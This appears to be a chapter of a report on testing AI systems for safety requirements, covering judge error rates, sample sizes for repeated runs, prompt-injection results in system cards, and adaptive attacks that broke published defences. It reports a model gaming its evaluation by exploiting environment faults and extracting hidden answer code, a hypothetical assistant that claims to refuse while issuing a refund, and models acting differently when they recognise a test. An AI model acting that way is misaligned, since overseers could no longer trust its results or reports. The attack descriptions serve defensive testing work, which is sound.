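Using several judges does not remove the disagreement. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated judges rated the same answers, and agreement (kappa) between them was only 0.47 to 0.66, though the broad trends were similar across judges. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20 per cent of samples. A detailed written definition can help. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*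 (2026), three models that read the same definition were unanimous more often than three people. Some of the people had labelled a conversation as financial harm and missed that it also counted as non-violent crime. Unanimous models can still share a mistake, and a newer model is not always the better judge. In *ASTRAL* (2025), Ugarte, Valle and colleagues found GPT-3.5 more accurate than GPT-4 at recognising unsafe responses.

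### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Let `a` be the true share of outputs that break the requirement. The judge catches a share of these, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags a share of the harmless outputs, its false positive rate (FPR). Harmless outputs make up `1 − a` of the total, so the rate that a tester should expect to measure is:

`measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)`

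Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each system's outputs. Yet system A measures 0.46 and system B 0.60. Only one combination of error rates fits each of these results, and for 100 outputs from each system it gives:

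| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures caught, out of 50 | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless outputs flagged, out of 50 | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Total flagged | 46 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts | 38 + 42 = 80 | 45 + 35 = 80 |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system. On system A most are missed failures, and on system B most are false alarms. A buyer who knew only that the judge was 80 per cent accurate would conclude that system A was safer.

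Judges' error rates do vary in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that two judges often misclassified as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Attacks that add gibberish to a question may also produce more nonsensical responses, which some judges count as successful attacks. One judge flagged responses that contained only the end-of-text marker.

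False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of the refund assistant's replies break a requirement, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of these. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 5.8 per cent of the other replies, which was JADES's false positive rate on one of Mu's datasets. The measured failure rate would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.058 × 0.99, or about 6.6 per cent, and only about one in seven flagged replies would be a real failure.

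A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

`a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)`

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, which is the correct rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. The judge's precision on system B is 45 out of 60, so the corrected rate would be 0.45. This removes the false alarms but does not add back the five failures that the judge missed.

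Both corrections rely on human labels to estimate the judge's errors. Estimates from one system may not hold for another, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack.

### Checking what the system did

The assistant might write, "I'm sorry, but I can't refund an order this old," and call the refund tool anyway. Anyone who reads only the reply will record a refusal, but the shop's program for comparing payments with orders will find the refund.

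A check on the resulting state errs mainly by missing problems that the requirement does not cover. For example, a check of the refund requirement would miss a leaked address. The tester also has to restore the records before each test, or a refund from an earlier run will look like a new failure.

Sometimes a program can calculate the right answer to a question posed in plain language. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked three language models about small artificial worlds, such as a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in it. For example, a model had to say which move was best from a given square. A separate program worked through every possible state and computed the exact answer. The best model passed 85 per cent of the tests, and the smallest did worse than random guessing. The method requires a complete mathematical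 description of the world the questions are about, and a shop, for example, has no such description of its customers.

An AI agent with access to a whole computer can do harm in more ways than a tester can list in advance. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model judge the complete record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, every tool call and what each tool returned. The judge may report that an attack worked only if the record contains an action that carried it out, so harmful words alone do not count as a failure. The judge can also see a harmful action when the agent claims to have refused.

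To check the judge's accuracy, people labelled 200 of these records without seeing its verdicts. The published figures imply that attacks had worked in 50 of them, and that the judge caught 48 of those and wrongly flagged five of the other 150. Its precision was 90.6 per cent and its recall (another name for the true positive rate) was 96 per cent. Its F1 score, an average of the two that is low if either is low, was 93.2 per cent.

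With these error rates, the judge would measure a true rate of 25 per cent as 26.5 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. But Ma and colleagues also use the judge to compare agents built on 11 models. The 200 records include only about 18 from each, too few to tell whether the judge errs equally often on all 11 models.

### Comparing outputs for related inputs

Much of what the assistant writes doesn't change any database record, and nobody can say exactly what the right reply would be. In 1998 T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output is unknown. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the tester asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. One example is the shop's earlier rule that adding a false claim must not change the refund, `refund(e + t) = refund(e)`.

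*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation generally as a set `R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ`, where `X` is the set of possible inputs and `Y` is the set of possible outputs. `R` contains every combination of `n` inputs and `n` outputs that counts as consistent. The shop's rule compares two e-mails, so `n` is 2. A relation doesn't have to require equal outputs. For example, if the shop doubles the price of an order in its test database, a full refund should double too.

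Once someone has written a relation, a program can apply it to any number of inputs without human labels. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They have since published *LLMORPH* (2026), a tool to which developers can add their own relations.

Like the shop's rule, metamorphic tests miss any error that a system makes consistently, and Barr and colleagues class the method as a partial oracle. The tests can also raise false alarms when a relation does not hold for every input. For example, one common relation for a program that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable is that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the answer. But "a cheap jacket" can be a complaint, while "an inexpensive jacket" is closer to praise, so a program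 that changes its answer may be right. With a language model, two outputs can also differ by chance alone.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

A system can also satisfy a check in a way that nobody intended. If the assistant could edit the order database, it could change a delivery date from last year to last week and then issue the refund, and the program that compares payments with orders would not flag the refund.

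METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was estimating the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some software tasks, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

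METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures and gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When METR left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a checklist item required a time horizon below 24 hours, only one of them would meet it, the point estimate under METR's standard rule.

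## Turning varying outputs into a pass or a fail

A tester needs to submit `'' OR 1=1` to the balance page only once. But the refund assistant may refuse to act on the e-mail about the manager's approval the first time, then request the refund when the tester sends the same e-mail again, so neither run is enough to decide whether the checklist item is met.

### Why the same e-mail can get different replies

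Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly by chance. If the model gives token `i` the score `zᵢ`, the usual rule turns this into the probability

`P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)`

where the sum runs over all tokens and `T` is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that at some point in the reply only two tokens are plausible. At a temperature of 1, the token that leads to a refusal has a probability of 98 per cent and the token that leads to a refund has 2 per cent, so the odds against the refund are 49 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 2,401 to 1, which brings the refund down to about 0.04 per cent. At temperature zero the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

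Some variation can remain even then, because computers round their sums. In the arithmetic that most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model's scores are very long sums, and the order in which the chips add the terms can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

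The input may also change without the tester noticing, for instance if the shop's software adds today's date. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that suppliers release new model versions and companies update the documents their systems retrieve. Either change can alter the system's behaviour even if the application's code stays the same, so a test result holds only for the version and settings tested.

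Fixing the temperature at zero helps developers check whether a change has broken something. But NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* notes that the model can still violate policy or be open to manipulation. A model that answers one e-mail correctly every time may also get the next one wrong every time. If the shop's customers will use the assistant at a temperature of 1, tests at zero also measure a different system from the one they will use.

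NVISO, a security firm, advises testers to stop asserting exact outputs and to check instead that behaviour stays within bounds. For the refund assistant, such a bound could be:

> At the settings customers will get, the assistant requests a refund that the policy forbids in less than 1 per cent of runs.

The shop still has to decide how many runs the tester makes and how many of them can fail before the item counts as not met.

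### Repeated attempts

A rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability `p`, it fails with probability `1 − p`, and `k` independent attempts all fail with probability `(1 − p)ᵏ`. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

`1 − (1 − p)ᵏ`

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 10 tries succeeds at least once 9.6 per cent of the time, and one with 100 tries 63 per cent of the time. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent lowers the figure for 100 tries to 9.5 per cent, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries is back at 63 per cent. A pass mark for single attempts is therefore not very informative without an estimate of how many attempts to expect.

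### How many runs a verdict needs

Suppose the tester sends the hostile e-mail 100 times and the assistant declines every time. The measured failure rate is zero, but a system that fails occasionally can also get through 100 runs without a failure. If the true rate is `p`, then `n` clean runs in a row have a probability of `(1 − p)ⁿ`. By convention, the tester treats a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate she cannot rule out is the 95 per cent upper bound:

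`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`, so `p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`, which is roughly `3/n`

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tester who passes only systems whose upper bound is below the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a system that exceeds the limit.

After 100 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95 per cent. An attacker with 100 tries against a system with that failure rate would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same formula applies to the tester's runs and the attacker's tries, so however many clean runs she makes, she cannot rule out that an attacker with the same number of tries would very probably succeed. To show that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5 per cent, she needs about 58 clean runs for every try the attacker has, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 is 58.4.

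The table gives the number of runs needed to show that the rate is below a limit, depending on how many failures the tester sees:

| Limit | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Two failures in 500 runs look like a rate of 0.4 per cent, comfortably within a 1 per cent limit. To find the upper bound, the tester looks for the rate at which two or fewer failures in 500 runs would have a probability of 5 per cent:

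`(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ + 500 p (1 − p)⁴⁹⁹ + 124,750 p² (1 − p)⁴⁹⁸ = 0.05`

The answer is about 1.25 per cent, so she has not shown that the assistant meets the limit. She has not shown that it breaks the limit either, which by the same standard would take at least ten failures in 500 runs. She can mark the item as met if there are no failures or only one, but two to nine failures leave the question open. Checklists usually have no column for an open question, so whoever writes the item has to state in advance whether such a result counts as a fail or requires more runs.

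Very small tests can also fail good systems. If the limit is 1 per cent, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. If the shop plans 628 runs and allows two failures, the same assistant fails the test only about 3 per cent of the time. The shop has to choose the plan before testing starts. A developer whose assistant fails in 2 per cent of runs has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no failures in a set of 100 runs, but if the developer repeats the set ten times, the chance that at least one set has no failures is 76 per cent. OWASP's rule that certifiers must report failed tests as well as passed ones therefore matters more here than it did for the balance page.

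The retest raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions after the two failures and then sees 500 clean runs. If the true failure rate was 0.4 per cent all along and the new instructions didn't change it, there was a 13 per cent chance of that result. The 500 runs are therefore only moderate evidence of a repair, whereas repeating one input was enough to confirm the repair on the balance page.

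The usefulness requirement needs the same treatment. The shop wanted its assistant to grant at least 190 of 200 deserved refunds. An assistant that grants exactly 190 has a measured rate of 95 per cent, but its true rate could be as low as about 92 per cent.

### Runs of one e-mail and the range of possible e-mails

This arithmetic accounts only for chance. It assumes that the judge's verdict on each run is correct and that the runs are a random sample of whatever the tester wants to know about. A tester who runs the e-mail about the manager's approval three thousand times can learn that this e-mail rarely works, but not how often an e-mail from a customer claiming to be the shop's auditor would work.

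Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. Testers use the attacks they tried to draw conclusions about a wider population of attacks, just as doctors use the patients in a trial to draw conclusions about a wider population of patients. The threat model must therefore define that population of attacks, including which goals attackers have and how often each comes up. A medical researcher can at least describe the patients who will receive the drug, but the shop has no list of future hostile e-mails to sample from, and attackers will not pick theirs at random.

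The average can also hide how failures are spread across e-mails. For example, the tester might try two assistants on ten hostile e-mails, running each e-mail many times. The first assistant fails on each e-mail in 10 per cent of runs, while the second always fails on one e-mail and never on the other nine. Both have an average failure rate of 10 per cent, but an attacker who finds the one e-mail that works against the second assistant will succeed every time they send it.

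Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate for a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose. A report that gave only the average would not have shown this change, which affects how much an attacker gains by retrying the same prompt.

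Repeated runs of a few prompts are therefore worth less than the same number of runs spread over many prompts. In one of its tests of Claude Opus 5, the developer Anthropic ran each prompt 10 times, for a total of 1,220 tests, which implies 122 prompts. Statisticians estimate how many independent tests such a set is worth with the formula

`effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)`

where `n` is the total number of runs, `m` is the number of runs per prompt and `ρ` measures how alike the results for the same prompt are, usually from 0 to 1. If `ρ` is 0, the 1,220 runs count in full, and if it is 1, they count as 122. At 0.5 they are worth about 222. For the refund assistant, 3,000 different hostile e-mails would be far better evidence than 3,000 copies of one, provided that they really differ in what might make them work.

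### Attempt counts in system cards

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card, and these documents vary widely in how much they include about repeated attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat compared documents up to May 2026. It reported that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for several different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score from an internal test with known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

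The fullest series of results comes from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. VentureBeat gives figures for its successor, Opus 4.6, operating a computer through a graphical interface. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 gives Gray Swan benchmark results for at most 15 attempts. The last column of the table shows the rate that the formula for repeated attempts predicts from the single-attempt rate.

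| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark, no added safeguards | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same newer benchmark, public service | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

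The prediction is too high in every row. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some test scenarios are much harder to break than others. Once an attacker has broken the easy ones, most further attempts go into scenarios that rarely or never break. The formula therefore overestimates the attacker's average success across many scenarios if the attacker learns nothing between attempts, though it is still right for a single scenario with a known rate.

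Anthropic's coding tests show the same clustering in more detail. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting, 0.56 per cent of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker should have broken about 27 scenarios at least once, but it broke 13. With an additional safeguard that inspects incoming text for hidden instructions, 0.18 per cent of attempts succeeded, in four scenarios.

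A buyer could reasonably require that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts in this test succeed, or that no attempt succeed in 200 tries at any scenario. Opus 5 would appear to pass the first rule and would fail the second, with or without the safeguard. Anthropic publishes both counts, so buyers can apply whichever rule suits their use.

Gray Swan built the newer benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. Anthropic says it retired the older benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and that the new one gives more information at low numbers of attempts. The change was sensible, but it means that nobody can extend the older series of 1, 10 and 100 attempts to Opus 5. Anthropic has since released newer models, and its *System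 Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports.

Some results include enough detail for readers to calculate the uncertainty themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude Haiku 5.5 could exploit known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The model gained the ability to run code of its choice in four of 410 runs. That rate, 0.98 per cent, is just under a 1 per cent limit, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 2.2 per cent.

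In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives margins of error for many of its figures and says it moved one cyber test to eight runs per model to narrow the error bars. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84 per cent of the time (±6 points) and Opus 5 did so 86 per cent of the time (±4 points). Anthropic rightly treats this difference as within the margin of error.

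The margins work less well near 0 and 100 per cent. One harmless-response rate in the same card is 99.90 per cent with a margin of 0.15 percentage points, which extends past 100 per cent, and rates of exactly 100 per cent have no margin. A common formula for margins gives zero when a test finds no failures, however few runs it had, so the `3/n` rule is more informative in that case.

It also helps with the most striking figure in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic tested the model in 129 web-browsing scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. Attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model used extended thinking without safeguards, and in none with the company's strongest safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated this as a sign that the problem might be solved for browsers. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will do, zero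 successes in 129 would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3 per cent of scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower that bound to 0.23 per cent, but ten attempts at the same scenario are far from independent. The test was probably harder than ordinary browsing, because Anthropic chose strong attacks and made sure that the model always saw them. The result is still good evidence of a large improvement over the previous model, which attackers broke in 81 scenarios when it had no safeguards.

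Small differences between test results deserve little weight. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Opus 5 in one set of computer-use tests, the measured success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.43 per cent. The company says the increase came from one more success in 2,800 attempts and is indistinguishable from noise.

### Who sets the limit

In the prompt-injection chapter of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic compares the model with its predecessors and competitors but does not say what rate of successful attacks would count as a fail. Whoever deploys the model has to set that limit. This is partly reasonable, because the developer does not know whether the model will issue refunds or sort photographs. But deployers may not know what limit is reasonable, and they can easily pick the model that does best in a supplier's table without deciding whether it is good enough.

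The shop first needs to consider how much harm a failure would do. If attackers send 200 hostile e-mails a year and 1 per cent of them win a refund for an £80 jacket, the shop loses about £160 a year, which hardly justifies 3,000 test runs. Leaking customers' addresses at the same rate would be much worse, because the shop cannot take the addresses back. A single limit for the whole assistant would be too strict for refunds or too lax for addresses.

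The number of attempts is harder to estimate. Anthropic calls the threat model in its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the details of the target system and risk detection with each attempt. This reasoning is fair for a shop that blocks a customer after a few suspicious requests. But Anthropic also warns in the same chapter that a single hidden instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. An attacker who plants one gets an attempt at every agent that visits, and no single victim sees more than one attempt. Attackers can also e-mail the shop from many accounts, although each account needs an order to refund.

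People disagree most about whether any attack success rate above zero is acceptable. Nobody would approve a web page that gave the customer database to one visitor in a hundred. An attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it, so a low average rate gives no protection against someone who already has an attack e-mail that works. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk that remains unsolved.

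No number of test runs can confirm a limit of zero, because `3/n` never reaches zero. Shops already accept some fraud, and human clerks also fall for invented stories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If OpenAI is right, a buyer who insists on zero will either find no product or choose a supplier willing to make a false promise.

Which side is right depends on what a failure can cause. A rate is a reasonable requirement when each failure does limited, known harm and the shop can detect repeated attempts. If even one successful attempt would be intolerable, no feasible number of clean runs is enough, and the shop should not let the outcome depend on the model's answer.

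For refunds, then, the owner might reason backwards from the loss. Suppose the shop blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests, and the owner will accept a 5 per cent chance that someone with 20 tries gets one wrong refund. Each try may then succeed at most 0.26 per cent of the time, and showing this takes about 1,170 clean runs:

> In 1,170 runs, the assistant requests no refund that the policy forbids. Each run uses the settings customers will get and a different hostile e-mail from the agreed threat model.

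## Fixed test lists and attackers who adapt

The shop now has 1,170 hostile e-mails, and the tester will want to use them again whenever the supplier updates the model. A fixed list is good at finding known weaknesses. If the assistant pays out in response to one of the e-mails, it has that weakness, and if last month's version refused the same e-mail, an old weakness has returned. A computer can easily rerun the list after every change to the model or its instructions, as Nancy Wang of the password-manager company 1Password recommends in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

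The shop learns much less from a clean result, because it covers only these e-mails on this version. The assistant has nothing like the balance page's placeholder, which protects a query even against strings that nobody has tried.

Attackers also search for failures rather than waiting to hit one by chance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, so the system looks perfect until someone deliberately searches for the bad input.

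According to Help Net Security, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev has proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt. Vassilev's practical aim is to make the search require more resources than attackers have. A fixed list of tests can't measure how much the search requires, because running the list involves no search.

### A checklist for testing defences

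Many researchers published defences to protect image classifiers against tiny pixel changes, reported good results, and saw others break the defences soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a checklist for evaluating such defences.

Its main requirement is an adaptive attack, in which the evaluator considers what could defeat the finished defence and tries everything that might work. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences. The evaluator must also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

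Several other items would suit the refund assistant. The evaluator should state a precise threat model and report how well the system works when nobody is attacking it. The evaluator should also check that the same attacks succeed without the defence, because hostile e-mails that fail against an unprotected assistant don't show whether the defence works. Another item is to report success rates per example. Suppose two attacks each break five of ten scenarios, with no overlap. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50 per cent, but an attacker who uses both breaks all ten.

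These items are much harder to mark than the one on SQL injection. The first is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly, and Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some worthless defences would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. Anyone can tick "performed adaptive attacks", but the value of the tick depends on how skilfully the evaluator attacked the defence.

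Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed that a defence could be tested against adaptive attacks and still fail. The share of new defences whose developers had tried such attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new tools. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

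### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers working on language models then repeated the mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from fixed lists or from weak automated attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attackers that learned from each response and had plenty of computing power. It also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring.

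| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the model's instructions | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that flags attacks | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

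Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Two of the defences based on wording had let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign, which relies on training, let through 2 per cent of the fixed attacks and 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. Knowing the defence helped the attacker but was not essential. Against MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with full knowledge.

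The percentages are not comparable across defences, because the team followed each developer's own test set-up and chose whichever attack looked most promising. The attackers also had advantages a dishonest customer would lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and did not study how hard it was. They accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what a small shop receives. But one skilled person can find an e-mail that works and pass it on to people with no skill.

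### Later tests and defences that held up

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later re-tested defences and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It took the highest attack success rate against each defence and averaged these rates across defences. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The defences that did best on the fixed test, including MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive attacks. The models and attackers differed from those in the 2025 study, so neither 50 nor 96 per cent is a general rate for attacks on MetaSecAlign.

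Some defences have survived serious attempts to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filtering system that its developers had people attack for more than 1,700 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that consistently draws out detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is good evidence for a narrow claim, but it comes from the developers and does not rule out jailbreaks that work on some of the questions.

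Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that a defence can hold in a short test and fail in a longer one. They hid three secrets in a model's instructions and let an automated attacker make ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, no defence had allowed what the paper counts as a critical leak. By round 277, all five single defences that relied on a model had allowed one. Each time, the scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped, so a tester who stopped early would have had little warning.

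Deep and colleagues detected no leaks in 15,000 attacks when a simple program blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, either alone or combined with the other defences. The experiment's design partly guaranteed this result, because they detected leaks by looking for much the same strings that the program blocked. A translated or encoded secret could have passed the program without being counted as a leak.

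The newest results suggest that adaptive tests also go out of date, because newer attacking models can find weaknesses that older ones miss. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 cooperating AI agents attacked various models in 100 invented scenarios. An attack succeeded if the model used a particular tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when older Gemini models ran the agents. When Argon itself ran them, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts at each, and in 66 after up to 320.

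These rates probably overstate the danger to a deployed product. The attackers' goals were mostly harmless, so a model was less likely to treat them as suspicious, and the researchers switched off the separate defences that Google places around its models. But the experiment shows that a report of "adaptive attacks found nothing" means little unless it includes the attacker's identity and budget. A second tester would also find it hard to repeat such a result because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, most researchers keep their attackers private for fear of misuse.

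### Automated scanners and human testers

Automated scanners are best at checking for a wide range of known weaknesses, and doing so often. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques on each of four models. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the search found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. A model that passes is not necessarily secure, but failing is a serious fault because the techniques are public and other developers already block them.

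FAR.AI also reported how much each search cost. Finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for the other two. These figures are more useful to a buyer than a bare pass, because few people would spend $14,200 to steal an £80 jacket. But they apply only to one particular search, and an attacker with a better idea might spend much less.

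People contribute mostly by noticing which attacks are worth trying. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that drew on expert guidance. For Grok, 63 of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the guided ones. In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. That comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people took part and only one of them had to succeed.

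Less than 1 per cent of attacks from a public competition worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may therefore be nearing its limit. But the attacks were a fixed list, written for other models and replayed, so the figure does not show how well people would do if they could study the new models and adapt. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is another reason not to rely entirely on familiar prompts.

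### After a failed item

When the balance page failed, its developer solved the problem by replacing one query. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the flaw in place. Most repairs to a model's behaviour are mitigations.

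The shop's quickest response to the e-mail about the manager's approval would be to block that phrase. The assistant would then pass a retest with the same e-mail, but a customer who claimed that head office had agreed would still get past it.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a larger version of this problem, which Anthropic faced in June 2026. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then trained a better filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, a figure confirmed by a US government body. This is a strong result, but it does not measure how well the filter blocks techniques that nobody has reported.

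Anthropic had also made Fable 5's filters stricter than at any earlier launch, knowing that they would block more harmless requests. One such request came from the writer at Resilient Cyber, who was using the model to look for research on jailbreaks. The filter blocked it, and an older model took over.

Retraining the model is no safer, since it can change unrelated behaviour. The model may also learn to refuse the e-mails it has seen but not new ones, as happened with the three defences trained on known attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing only with attacks that the developer used in training. The shop should withhold some of its hostile e-mails from the supplier for testing.

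The retest also needs a new attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one made after the defence is complete, and the attack must take any later changes to the defence into account. A proper retest of the refund assistant would repeat the old hostile e-mails, then the 200 deserved refunds to check that the assistant is still useful, and finally have someone who knows about the repair try to get round it. A program can do most of the first two jobs overnight. The last may cost as much as the original test, and the shop has to pay for it again after every repair.

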